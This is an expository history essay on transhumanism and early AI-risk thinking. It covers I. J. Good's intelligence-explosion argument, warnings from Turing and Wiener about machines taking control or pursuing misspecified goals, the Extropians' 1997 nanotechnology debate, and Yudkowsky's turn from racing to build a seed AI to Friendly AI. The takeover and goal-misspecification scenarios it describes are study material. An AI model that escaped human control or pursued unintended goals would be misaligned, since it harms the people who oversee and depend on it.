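# Transhumanism and AI research, and the tension between techno-optimism and caution

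## What transhumanism is, and how AI research had left its founding aim

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome ageing, disease and the limits of human minds and bodies. In the 1990s a small number of transhumanists began to argue that a machine much cleverer than any person could deliver most of what they hoped for, and some came to think that it might kill everyone instead. Most professional researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) ignored or scoffed at these ideas for the better part of twenty years. The warnings therefore came from enthusiasts for technology rather than from the professionals who might have been expected to issue them. The reasons lie in what transhumanists wanted and in AI researchers' departure from their field's founding aim.

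The transhumanist programme begins with human enhancement, the use of technology to raise human capacities such as lifespan or intelligence above the normal range. Its methods already exist in some form, and include drugs that improve concentration, genetic tests on embryos, prostheses and medicine against ageing. The movement got its reputation from more radical projects. One is cryonics, which Robert Ettinger launched in 1962 with a proposal to freeze the dead until medicine can repair them. Another is mind uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer. A technician would scan a brain in great detail, perhaps by feeding thin slices of it into a microscope, reconstruct the network of neurons from the scan, add a computational model of each type of neuron, and run the result on a powerful computer. If this worked, the mind would carry on as software, with its memories and personality,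 in a robot body or a virtual world, though transhumanists disagree about whether the original person would have survived. The programme's most distant goal is the posthuman, a being descended from humans, or made from them, whose capacities far exceed those of any present human.

The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 as a name for the belief that the human species can transcend itself as a whole. He believed man would remain man while realising new possibilities of his own nature. The modern sense drops that restriction. In 1990 the philosopher Max More, who soon afterwards co-founded the Extropy Institute in California, applied the word to philosophies that seek to carry intelligent life beyond its present human form through science and technology.

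### Superintelligence and Good's argument

Superintelligence could in principle supply everything else on the transhumanist list. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best humans in practically every field, including medicine, genetics and the study of the brain. Anyone who wants to live for a thousand years therefore has an interest in it.

An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in machine intelligence as machines design better machines. The Singularity is the expected moment when smarter-than-human intelligence transforms the world in ways that can't be predicted. The explosion is a mechanism, which may or may not work, and the Singularity is its supposed effect, but writers often treat them as one idea. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues remark in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that later authors simply gave the explosion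 the newer name. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, recalling a conversation with John von Neumann, wrote of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history, caused by technological progress in general. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge established the popular version in 1993, when he forecast superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era shortly after.

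The argument for the explosion comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The reasoning then runs as follows:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
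2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same in their turn, so that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. Hence the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

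The machine's superiority as a designer follows almost directly from the definition, but the speed of later improvement does not. Each round of improvement might be harder than the last, and a machine that outdoes every human engineer might still need years to produce a slightly better successor. Good (1962) had considered a version of this objection three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case computers would be fantastically useful for retrieving information and would write uninspired poetry, but he thought the odds were against it. An editor of the volume was less sure, and added a note that some scientific problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time.

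Good also considered whether anyone could, or would, build the first such machine. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had joked that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that whoever could build a machine of ordinary human intellect could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the money. In his 1962 essay, he argued that the hard part is building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times more, but for a small percentage on top of that, people could build a baby Newton. They could then educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design something larger and cheaper. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. By 1965 he said only that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely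 than not be built in the twentieth century. Both forecasts failed, but that does not refute his argument, which does not depend on when the machine is built.

Good wrote in his 1962 essay that if machines turned out to have a ceiling, the main hope for explosive progress would lie in specially bred men and women. He added that the ceiling might last only until these geniuses worked on the problem. Enhanced humans and intelligent machines were already alternative routes to the same end, a generation before a transhumanist movement existed to debate them. Good also noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. That would solve the problem of motive but make the machine much harder to control.

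Good's 1965 argument ends with a proviso about control, which people who quote the passage usually leave off, as Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good expected the machine itself to explain how to control it, but we could trust its explanation only if it were already docile, and he had no account of how to make it so. In an earlier report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings, but he did not say how to do that. In 1998, at eighty-two, he wrote a biographical note for an award, which Barrat found among Good's papers. In it Good suspected that "survival" in his famous opening sentence should read "extinction", because international competition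 would prevent people from stopping the machines from taking over. He explained that he had written the original sentence during the Cold War.

### What the first generation had to say about control

Like Good, Turing raised the matter, in two talks for the BBC in 1951. In one, he said that even if people might keep thinking machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments", the species should feel greatly humbled. He called the danger remote, though not astronomically remote. In the other, he said that the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so they would soon outstrip us, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", but he did not say whether he objected to this. The talks are full of irony, much of it at the expense of intellectuals afraid for their jobs, and scholars still dispute how far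 he meant them as a warning.

Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, had a more exact worry than Turing's. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines which learn may develop strategies their programmers did not foresee, and may do so faster than the programmers can follow. If a government trains a machine on war games whose rules for winning differ from what the country really wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices everything else, including national survival. Wiener compared this to the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carrying water and nearly drowns because he cannot make it stop. The machine only has to be good at pursuing the goal it was given, and too quick for anyone to correct that goal in time; it need not be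 hostile or even especially clever. Wiener did not expect a technical fix to remove the difficulty, because he thought a machine could not be both completely subservient and completely intelligent.

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI as a field, took the opposite view. He agreed that people must keep the computer's goals attuned with their own, but added, "I am not convinced that this will be difficult." Khatchadourian (2015), in *The Doomsday Invention*, quotes the remark without any supporting argument. Simon was building AI programs, while Turing, Wiener and Good were mathematicians who considered the subject from its edges or before it began.

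### The retreat to narrow problems

AI got its name and research programme in 1955, when three mathematicians and an IBM programmer proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College. They wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, "and improve themselves". The founding aim was therefore general, and it included the self-improvement on which Good's argument depends.

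The early results were encouraging. One program proved many theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics, and found a more elegant proof of one of them than the book's own. Another learned to beat its own programmer at draughts. According to Khatchadourian, the trouble started when such programs left the laboratory and proved useless. Even picking up a ball required an overwhelming number of computations. Disappointment brought on the first of several "A.I. winters", periods when the field lost both funding and reputation. In Britain, a damning report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973 preceded deep cuts to university research, and in time researchers avoided naming the field in grant applications.

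Researchers responded sensibly by dividing the mind into functions, such as vision and speech, and working on one at a time. A computer that could recognise objects might not be an artificial intelligence in the 1955 sense, but it could help to guide a forklift. However, nobody's daily work was aimed at reproducing the whole mind any more. Someone who spends a career detecting edges in photographs has no professional reason to ask what a machine with every human faculty would do, and amid the technical difficulties of the 1970s and 1980s the question came to seem faintly ridiculous. According to Khatchadourian, the main professional association of AI researchers gave almost no attention to the ethical and social implications of the work before 2007.

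He argues that this explains why transhumanists took over the question. He writes that the field created room for outsiders "to imagine more freely what the technology might look like" when it dismissed its founding goals. While the scientists tried to build working devices, the transhumanists wanted to know what those devices would ultimately lead to.

This explanation has a good deal of merit, but it doesn't fit the dates well. Good complained in 1965 that people so seldom made his point about control outside science fiction. That was before the first AI winter, when researchers still held the large aim and expected to reach it soon. Outsiders were already discussing control. In *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, a feature for the business magazine *Fortune*, Burck (1964) told readers that the computer was lending reality to the ancient fear of being overwhelmed by one's own creations. If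 most AI researchers had little to say about control while they were confident of success, then the loss of that confidence can explain why they continued to say little, but not why they said little in the first place.

Not everyone gave up the founding aim. Simon told an interviewer that he saw "no discernible limits" to what people could program computers to do (Staples, 1983, in *Computer Intelligence*). Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, never gave up the general aim, and his essay *Why People Think Computers Can't* contains an everyday version of Good's argument, in which a child who worked at learning how to learn better, instead of at filling pails with sand, might achieve "exponential learning growth". Minsky also shared the transhumanists' hopes. In 1994 he wrote in *Scientific American* that robots would inherit the earth,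 but that they would be our children. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had used nearly the same image for the title of his book *Mind Children* (1988), which describes a robot surgeon uploading a conscious patient's brain layer by layer.

These men were prominent in the field, and transhumanists could read them as allies, but they also saw dangers. Minsky warned in 1984 that it is risky to hand our wishes to a powerful servant without understanding how it will carry them out, which is close to Wiener's point. His warning appeared in the afterword to a science-fiction story by Vinge, so Good's complaint about where such things were said still held. Moravec granted in 1988 that intelligent machines could threaten human existence, but argued that we might have to hurry towards them anyway, as a defence against other threats. Good had given much the same reason for haste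 in 1965.

Khatchadourian's explanation therefore needs narrowing. A few AI researchers imagined superhuman machines as freely as any transhumanist did, and had better credentials, but they did not turn the control of such machines into a research problem with its own methods and students. Simon doubted that control was difficult, and Moravec regarded the machines as our rightful heirs, which made losing control of them less of a disaster. Their colleagues might have objected, but they were occupied with practical work such as guiding forklifts. The research problem was still neglected in the 1990s, when the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote his first paper on superintelligence. He argued that people would create superior artificial intellects if someone found a way to guarantee that they would never harm human beings, and would probably create them even if no one did. Khatchadourian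 notes that Bostrom's readers were mostly other transhumanists.

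## The Extropians and their disputes over dangerous technology, 1988–2006

Bostrom found many of those readers among the Extropians, the mostly libertarian transhumanists gathered around the Extropy Institute and its mailing list. Max More and Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, had started the magazine *Extropy* in California in 1988. The list followed in 1991, and the institute soon after. The institute also held conferences, though More (1997) admitted in *History of transhumanism* that attendees of the 1995 conference waited two years for the printed proceedings. Much of the arguing took place by e-mail.

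The subscribers included the economist Robin Hanson, the programmer Hal Finney, the Swedish neuroscientist Anders Sandberg and a self-taught teenager named Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom joined in 1996 as a graduate student in London. Members answered one another's messages line by line, often with jokes. Sandberg later told Khatchadourian that following the list was like listening in on the debates of the Italian Futurists or the early Surrealists. Subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private, so the public archive begins only in 1996.

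According to Khatchadourian, the Extropians advocated building a superintelligence as a means to their other goals, which included the settlement of the universe.

### More's principles

More wrote the group's creed and kept revising it. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) defined extropy as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement, and an Extropian as anyone who seeks to increase it. The word plays on entropy, the measure of disorder in physics. In *Principles of Extropy*, More (2003) wrote that extropy is only a metaphor for whatever contributes to our flourishing, not a real force that brings progress about. Progress would then depend on what people do.

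This helps to explain "dynamic optimism", one of the values in the early versions of the principles. (The others were boundless expansion, self-transformation, intelligent technology and spontaneous order, the libertarian idea that good institutions can grow without a central planner.) Dynamic optimism is a rule about how to act rather than a forecast. A dynamic optimist may think a cure for cancer is unlikely, but he still looks for the approach most likely to work and puts his effort there, because people who are sure of failure don't try. More contrasted this attitude with both pessimism and blind faith in progress. Anyone can follow the rule while believing that a technology is extremely dangerous, though someone who has trained himself to look for opportunities may examine dangers less closely. In the late summer of 1997, however, the list's members spent nearly three weeks discussing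 one danger.

### Could defence keep pace with attack?

Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed construction of objects molecule by molecule, using machines too small to see. The engineer Eric Drexler argued for it in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). The book's central device is the assembler, a machine that could join molecules into almost any stable structure. An assembler could presumably build copies of itself, which could then build more.

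Suppose a replicator weighs a millionth of a millionth of a gram, about as much as a bacterium, and copies itself once an hour. After *n* hours there are 2ⁿ replicators. They weigh about a kilogram after 50 hours, more than a billion tonnes after 90, and about 1.3 trillion tonnes after 100, roughly the dry weight of all life on Earth. If each copy took a day, they would need fourteen weeks to reach that weight instead of four days. Real machines would slow down as they ran short of energy and nearby raw material, so these figures are the worst case. Still, they show why a defender has to act early, since the replicators weigh only a kilogram halfway through the four days.

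Bostrom (1997) opened the dispute on 18 August with *Hanson antiproliferation method?*, which asked how to deal with the spread of weapons of mass destruction. He thought that even early nanotechnology might be able to eliminate all intelligent life on Earth, and he mentioned world government as one possible answer, a provocative suggestion on a libertarian list. Bostrom had heard people defend everyone's right to own a nuclear weapon. He replied that each bomb could kill more than a million people and that probably more than one person in a million would use theirs, so everybody would die.

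Most of the replies came under the subject line *Goo prophylaxis*. "Grey goo" was the usual name for replicators that consume everything in their path. Sandberg objected that people overestimate huge disasters, underestimate small and common ones, and turn to authoritarian solutions when frightened. Bostrom accepted this for disasters such as Chernobyl, but he put grey goo and all-out nuclear war in a separate class, which he thought people underestimated. He said the difference between Chernobyl and grey goo was greater than the difference between a car accident and Chernobyl. Sandberg (1997), in *Re: Goo prophylaxis*, had doubted that there was much evidence for such an underestimate, and Bostrom offered none in his answer. But his classification did not depend on that evidence, because a disaster that kills everyone is worse than Chernobyl whether or not people underestimate it.

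Members also disagreed about how much time the defenders would have. In *Goo prophylaxis*, Carl Feynman (1997) granted that an army facing fully developed nanomachines would be like a bear fighting a helicopter gunship. But he did not think anyone could develop such machines in one leap, because it takes a stiff tool to assemble a stiffer material. Starting from protein, which is about as stiff as nylon, engineers would have to work through materials resembling Kevlar, quartz and sapphire before they reached diamond. Each stage would take thousands of genius-years. By the time anyone had diamond weapons, the world would have years of experience fighting with cruder ones.

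Bostrom answered that a long, slow road might still contain one short step with a huge military payoff, after which the leader could easily defeat a rival one generation behind. In a message that Bostrom quoted, Damien Sullivan argued that the leader would be less secure than that because the trailing laboratories could collaborate. Bostrom also expected rapid progress because of AI. If superintelligence came first, it could do a thousand genius-years of design in a short time, and nanotechnology would mature almost at once. Feynman entirely agreed, so his argument that the defenders would be safe holds only if superintelligence comes late.

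Feynman questioned why the leader would attack at all. He pointed out that nanotechnology makes conquest cheaper but also less profitable, since a country that can make nearly anything has little to gain from its neighbours' land or minerals. Bostrom replied that half the universe was at stake, along with the chance to remove an enemy who might strike later. Grant (1997), in *Re: Goo prophylaxis*, made fun of the idea that the first nanotechnological power would rule the world. He imagined Extropians in 1937 saying the same about the first nuclear power, and Extropians in 1337 about gunpowder. The precedents support him, since the United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and did not conquer the world with them. But gunpowder and bombs do not copy themselves, so a leader's power in those cases grew only as fast as its factories.

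The most detailed exchange, between Sandberg and Yudkowsky, was about a battle at close quarters. Sandberg modeled his defense on the immune system. A city would have diamond walls divided into compartments, and tiny tubes inside the walls would signal a break-in. The defenders would seal an infected compartment, turn it into an inert scar and release simple "antibodies" to make the invading machines, or "goo," stick together. He expected the defenders to produce antibodies faster than an enemy could produce goo, because an antibody has only one job, while the goo has to reproduce, breach the walls and defend itself.

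In *Re: Goo prophylaxis*, Yudkowsky (1997), then seventeen, worried about "black goo", goo designed as a weapon. He argued that no shell withstands explosives. Goo surrounding a city could blast off a layer, absorb the debris and repeat until the city was the size of an apple core. The goo would have unlimited material to draw on, unlike the city. The attackers could also use antibodies of their own.

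Yudkowsky wrote that an immune system works only if defence has an advantage over offence. Sandberg called this "the crux" and said that defence was easier. Explosives suggest that structures are easier to break than to make, which favours the attacker. But a defender only has to make the goo inert, which Yudkowsky conceded is easier than keeping it active. Neither man had any measurements, and Yudkowsky admitted that his picture of molecular war came partly from Conway's Game of Life, a computer simulation in which a single particle can wreck an enormous pattern. Forste (1997), in *Goo prophylaxis*, reminded him that this kind of nanotechnology did not exist yet and that he should write about it in the conditional.

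By the end, Sandberg and Yudkowsky also nearly agreed on where the defences would have to be. Sandberg wanted immune systems everywhere, to protect the Himalayas, squirrels and grass. Yudkowsky wanted them in the air, the water and the Earth's molten core, because a defender could destroy a spore of goo but not a sea of it. If this proved impossible, he proposed moving everyone into separate space colonies before anyone released the technology.

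### The failed consensus

On 3 September Bostrom (1997), in *Goo prophylaxis: consensus*, listed four points on which he thought the list might nearly agree:

1. If research continues, someone will eventually develop nanotechnology.
2. An immune system would not work unless it was global.
3. Without a global immune system, all life on Earth would soon become extinct if everybody could make nanomachines.
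4. Ethics aside, a nanotechnological power that could eliminate its competitors would gain more than it lost by doing so.

The four proposed points did not win consensus. Sullivan (1997), in *Re: Goo prophylaxis: consensus*, rejected all of them. He saw no reason to assume that Drexler's machines were possible, and he doubted that game theory had surpassed our evolved morality. He noted that rich countries had the power to wipe out poor ones and had not done so. Curt Adams (1997), in the same thread, remarked that his own immune system worked quite nicely without being global. He argued that any immune system fails at some point, and that if the world has only one, everyone dies when it fails. Feynman preferred several overlapping systems for the whole Earth and "utterly" disagreed with the fourth point.

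The third point won more agreement. Feynman accepted it for human life, and added that underground bacteria might survive because nobody would bother to exterminate them. Adams accepted it for life in its current form, but not for life as people might modify it. The next day, Bostrom revised the list to allow for several immune systems and to refer only to human extinction. Sandberg complained that the summary favored Bostrom's view. Bostrom replied that he had been looking for a consensus of the wise, whom he defined as those who by and large agreed with Mr. Bostrom.

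This is how the dispute made human extinction a subject of debate. Critics who rejected Bostrom's politics still agreed that if replicators became widely available without matching defences, they would kill everybody. These critics then had to ask what the defences should be and who should control them. Bostrom thought that the first power to acquire the technology might be justified in disarming its rivals. Finney suspected that any argument for pre-emptive strikes contained a mistake, because ethics reflects long experience of what such actions lead to. Bostrom answered that traditional ethics had developed in very different circumstances and also included rules against pork and condoms. I think Finney's point deserves a better answer, because the case for striking first rested on guesses about machines that nobody had built.

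Yudkowsky came to see the same danger as a reason to speed up AI development. Bostrom included the danger in his introduction to the movement, *What is Transhumanism?*, which has an entry on the extinction of intelligent life and calls the risks as enormous as the potential benefits. In May 2001, he told the list about a paper on threats of this size (Bostrom 2001, *Existential Risks*).

Later work made accidents look less likely. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, argued that molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines, and that systems without them are simpler and more efficient. In 1997, Yudkowsky had similarly proposed machines that could copy themselves only in groups and on instructions from outside. These designs protect careful builders from their own mistakes but do not stop someone who wants a weapon, and by September 1997 both Bostrom and Yudkowsky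 considered deliberate attack the greater danger.

### Superintelligence on the list

In 1998 Hanson tried to get the same kind of scrutiny for Vinge's Singularity. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment, including Good, Minsky, Moravec and Drexler. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and the discussion moved to the Extropians' list from 6 to 20 September. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprinted eight of the comments, including those by More, Sandberg, Bostrom and Hanson, but none by Good, Minsky or Moravec.

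Vinge reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and that the progress that follows will be harder to understand than any in the past. Hanson thought the idea depended entirely on its timing. In *Singularity – Clarifying Timing Claims*, he wrote that Vinge expected within a few years what most people would accept could happen over a billion, and had given no analysis to support this. Max More also disputed the timing. Hanson said he would settle for agreement that Vinge had no coherent analysis. Yudkowsky offered his own instead, but Hanson found its assumptions too unusual for it to replace Vinge's.

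Bostrom was more interested in whether people could influence the outcome. He objected to defining the Singularity as unpredictable, because people who can know nothing about the world afterwards have no reason to try to make it go well. He believed that the builders of a superintelligence could shape its values, and that it would not rebel merely because it was clever. It might in principle devote itself to turning the universe into park benches, but he found it hard to imagine why anybody would build such a machine. He said a superintelligence could end up with unintended values if someone made a serious mistake.

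Bostrom expected superintelligence to have the values of its creators unless they blundered. Wiener had argued nearly forty years earlier that such mistakes are easy to make, but Bostrom did not yet think them likely. He was more pessimistic about nanotechnology, expecting replicators to kill everyone unless people built a defence in time.

### The Proactionary Principle

The Extropy Institute eventually produced a general rule for judging new technologies. Fight Aging!'s *The Proactionary Principle* (2004) traces it to the institute's Vital Progress Summit in February 2004, which Minsky supported and where Ray Kurzweil was a keynote participant. The rule opposed the precautionary principle, versions of which appear in many environmental treaties. The strong version, known as the Wingspread Declaration, calls for precautions whenever an activity raises threats of harm, even if science has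 not fully established cause and effect, and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The weaker Rio Declaration of 1992 applies only to serious or irreversible damage and supports only cost-effective measures.

More's *The Proactionary Principle* puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. They must show that the harm is severe and significantly probable, count the benefits a restriction would sacrifice, and treat natural and technological risks on the same basis. If the activity has benefits, they must also discount the harm according to how well people could adapt to it. Any restriction that meets these requirements must be proportionate to the probable effects.

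If ecologists suspected that a crop modified to resist insects was harming wild species but had not shown how, the Wingspread rule would call for precautions, and the company would have to prove its case before planting. More's rule would instead place the burden of proof on the ecologists. They would have to compare the suspected harm with the food that farmers would lose without the crop and the pesticides that farmers would spray in its place, and the result might be a strip of unplanted land and some monitoring instead of a ban. The Rio rule might well lead to the same strip of land. More rejected every version of the precautionary principle, but much of his argument works only against the strong ones.

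More's criticism works well against strong versions of the precautionary principle. He observed that defenders of precaution tend to assume that restrictions do no harm, although banning a pesticide or a medicine may cause deaths. A strong precautionary rule, applied consistently, would therefore forbid the ban as well as the product. He also argued that people learn by acting, and in a lecture on nanotechnology he complained that precaution encourages us to reason from an armchair about a technology that we could only understand by trying it (More, 2006). Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, describe the same division in public policy between those who would act and fix problems along the way and those who would resolve them before acting.

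The obvious objection is that some problems leave nobody to fix them. The futurist Jamais Cascio proposed a rule to meet it in 2006, the year the Extropy Institute closed. *Cascio's Reversibility Principle* (2006) reports that he wanted a strong bias towards decisions that people can reverse if harm becomes more likely, though he would also count the benefits lost by holding back. The Kurzweil Library's *Dangerous Knowledge* (2006) connects his proposal with the online publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome. A government cannot withdraw a genome that thousands of people have copied the way it can withdraw a crop from sale.

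More's principle contains an answer. One of his criteria for choosing between measures was to give irreversible impacts priority over transient ones. His discount for adaptation also would not reduce the weight given to extinction, because nobody can adapt to it. More (2005), in a ten-part version of *The Proactionary Principle*, added a requirement to revisit each decision after conditions have changed.

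These provisions conflict with others in the same text. More also gave known threats priority over hypothetical ones, immediate threats over distant ones, and more certain threats over less certain ones. Suppose a technology has one chance in a thousand of killing all 6.4 billion people alive in 2004, and a familiar disease will certainly kill one million. The technology's expected toll is 6.4 million deaths, so ranking threats by expected value would put it first, while the preference for known and certain threats would put the disease first. More told his readers to follow both rules. The extinction risk might not even qualify for restrictions, since he required a significant probability without specifying a threshold.

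Nanotechnological weapons are a hypothetical and distant threat, and a poor subject for learning by experiment. One contributor to *Re: Goo prophylaxis* expected laboratories to start work on countermeasures almost immediately, and noted that they would probably have to make destructive goo to test them.

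## The Singularity Institute's turn from hastening AI to fearing it, 1996–2013

After the nanotechnology dispute of 1997, Yudkowsky was convinced that self-copying machines might kill everyone, and he thought a superintelligence would be the best protection against them. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to build one as quickly as possible. By his own account, he had realised by the end of 2002 that the AI he had been planning would have killed everyone. The institute kept its name for another decade and spent much of that time warning people about projects like the one it was founded to pursue.

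Yudkowsky gave the fullest account of this change in a series of blog posts in 2008, which he later collected as *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* (2017). He wrote about his younger self in the third person, as "Eliezer1997" or "Eliezer2001". He warned that memory is fallible and said that rereading his old work would be too painful. Some of that work survives, and his account does not always match it.

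### The argument of 1997

Yudkowsky grew up distrusting critics of technology. In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), he recalls reading, at nine, a book by the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle that argued against then-popular predictions of famine and resource exhaustion. His father used to say that modern regulators would have outlawed the car to protect the saddle industry. Yudkowsky concluded as a boy that anyone who solemnly said technology has risks as well as benefits was either seeking applause or planning to regulate it out of existence.

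None of this shows that a superintelligence would treat people well. At first he simply felt that a very intelligent being would be a moral one. Then he tried to prove that building it was right, with an argument that he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*:

1. Either life has a meaning, so that some outcomes really are better than others, or it has none.
2. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero, and that possibility makes no difference to any choice. We can therefore act as if life had a meaning.
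3. People have argued for 2,500 years about what the meaning is, so the problem is probably too hard for them.
4. A superintelligence could solve it, and would act on the answer.
5. We should therefore build a superintelligence.

He argued that anyone who said the machine would wipe out humanity must believe either that doing so is right, which seemed unlikely, or that nothing is right, in which case building the machine couldn't be wrong.

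The second step is stronger than it looks. Let *p* be the probability that life has a meaning, and let *U(A)* and *U(B)* be the values of two actions if it does. If life has no meaning, both actions are worth 0, so their expected values are *p·U(A)* and *p·U(B)*. The first action therefore has the higher expected value whenever *U(A)* is larger than *U(B)*, however small *p* is, as long as it is not zero. Yudkowsky later noticed that the step works equally well if every outcome is worth 100 when life has no meaning, because only differences in value affect a choice. He had been thinking of value as a kind of stuff that the universe either contained or lacked.

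The serious mistake is in the fourth step. He assumed that any mind that worked out what it should do would have to do it, and that whatever compelled every possible mind must be what people mean by "right". In *That Tiny Note of Discord* he calls this equation unconsidered and unjustified. Without it, there is a third possibility, that human lives may matter a great deal by the standards people use when they call something right, but no argument would make an arbitrary machine care about them. The machine could then understand human morality perfectly and kill everyone anyway, and its builders would have done something terrible. If someone gives each of the three possibilities a one-in-three chance, the case in which nothing matters drops out, as before, leaving even odds of a splendid future or extinction.

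At the time, he also had an answer to the objection that nobody can derive an "ought" from pure logic. He thought the same reasoning could prove that nothing exists, since every real thing would have to come from another real thing. He grouped morality with existence and consciousness as problems that lay outside human concepts and might need new physics, perhaps involving quantum mechanics. This gave him another reason to hand them to a superintelligence. In 2008, he concluded that nobody can make clever plans around the gaps in their own understanding.

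Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* that no series of justifications can start from nothing and persuade an empty mind. He had once believed that even an empty mind would see that it ought to think about morality. But thinking means running a particular computation, he wrote in *Could Anything Be Right?*, and a mind must already expect more from that computation than from a Ouija board. This does not disprove Kant's view that reason alone can tell any rational being how to behave, but someone who plans to build an AI needs better assurance than the fact that nobody has refuted that view.

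### Outracing nanotechnology

Yudkowsky says he first began to doubt his technophilia in 1997 or 1998, when he heard fellow enthusiasts say that nanotechnology would be easy to manage. He remembers that they promised unassailable diamond walls, and that he replied that diamond does not withstand a nuclear weapon. The archive of the Extropians' mailing list confirms the exchange about walls. But Bostrom had started that discussion by raising the danger of extinction, so Yudkowsky learned more about the danger from other transhumanists than his story of a lone dissenter among complacent optimists suggests.

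He asked himself how he could have missed something so obvious, and decided he must have been too attached to the benefits. But he didn't revisit the conclusions he had reached in that frame of mind. He decided that "we had to run full steam ahead on AI", as he had intended all along, but now for a different reason.

In *SITE* (2000), a message to the Extropians' list on 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky announced a document of about 400 kilobytes with a target date of 2010. *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) proposed a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence it gained each time. Yudkowsky thought AI was the best candidate for creating the Singularity and nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. He set 2010 as his deadline for beating nanotechnology but did not call it the most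 likely date, and he would have preferred 2005. He allowed that both technologies might develop more slowly, but he was unwilling to count on it.

The first product was to be an AI that helped programmers find errors in their code. Companies would adopt it to save money, an industry would grow up around it, and volunteers would improve its freely available core. Eventually the project would rent supercomputers for what Yudkowsky called the Last Program. He hoped that rich people in Silicon Valley would support the work, that politicians would not interfere, and that opponents of technology would be preoccupied with other issues. If governments tried to regulate AI, he thought supporters should resist or evade the rules, and that the work might have to move to Australia or even China. He defined failure as any event that sterilised the Earth and destroyed all intelligent life in the solar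 system, and wrote that billions of deaths short of that would "probably count as at least a partial failure".

The AI was to improve itself until it could "decide what to do next". The longest section covers what to do if nanotechnology comes first, and the table of contents has headings for patents, non-profit status and the emotions of transhumanism, but none for the AI's goals. This omission fits what Yudkowsky remembered eight years later, since someone who expects a machine to discover what is right has no need to tell it. An appendix argued that AI would be easier to develop than enhanced human intelligence. Yudkowsky returned to that comparison in 2025, when he proposed enhancement as a protection against AI.

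Yudkowsky founded the institute in July 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. By April 2001 he had added a note to the plan calling much of it obsolete. He now thought a private research team could perhaps build the seed AI in three stages, without an industry or public code. He had therefore changed his methods a good deal, favouring a smaller and more secretive project, but his aim was the same. That year he sent a notice to the Foresight Institute, the nanotechnology organisation Drexler had co-founded, which published it as *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. The notice gave the Singularity Institute's long-term purpose as "to directly implement the Singularity".

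### Friendly AI and the decision to stop

In the same notice he wrote that the institute was beginning to promote Friendly AI to other projects. This was his name for AI designed so that its goals remain good for humans as it improves itself. According to Yudkowsky, in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he had begun in 2000 to work full-time on how to put a morality into an AI, after years of finding reasons not to. He first considered it as a contingency plan, in case machines did not discover morality for themselves. LessWrong's summary of the post calls this a line of retreat: once he had somewhere else to stand, he could slowly reconsider his old beliefs. (LessWrong is the online forum on rationality that grew out of the institute's work.)

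*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), the institute's first long treatment of the problem, set out the design features that Yudkowsky thought would produce a benevolent AI. It also analysed how an AI's psychology would probably differ from a human's. The difference matters because people who expect a machine to be kind or spiteful are usually basing that expectation on how humans behave.

He did not slow down after recognising the problem, and *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* gives two reasons. The first is that he still felt the future could not really be lost. If humanity survived nanotechnology, he thought, the intelligence explosion would follow, and the resulting AI would be too clever to go wrong. He compares himself to a teenager who knows that car accidents happen but doesn't wear a seat belt. The second reason is status. People in the field respected those who had code, or at least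 said they were ready to write some, and he did not want to admit that he wasn't ready.

Yudkowsky says that late in 2002 he looked back at his 1997 proposals, saw what they would have done, so far as they were coherent enough to do anything, and decided that he had to stop. He concluded that the only rule that would have saved him in his earlier ignorance was to refuse to proceed "until I know positively that the ground is safe". That rule puts the whole burden of proof on the builder, as the strong precautionary principle does. He had adopted the principle for AI little more than a year before the Extropy Institute's summit set out to oppose it for technology in general.

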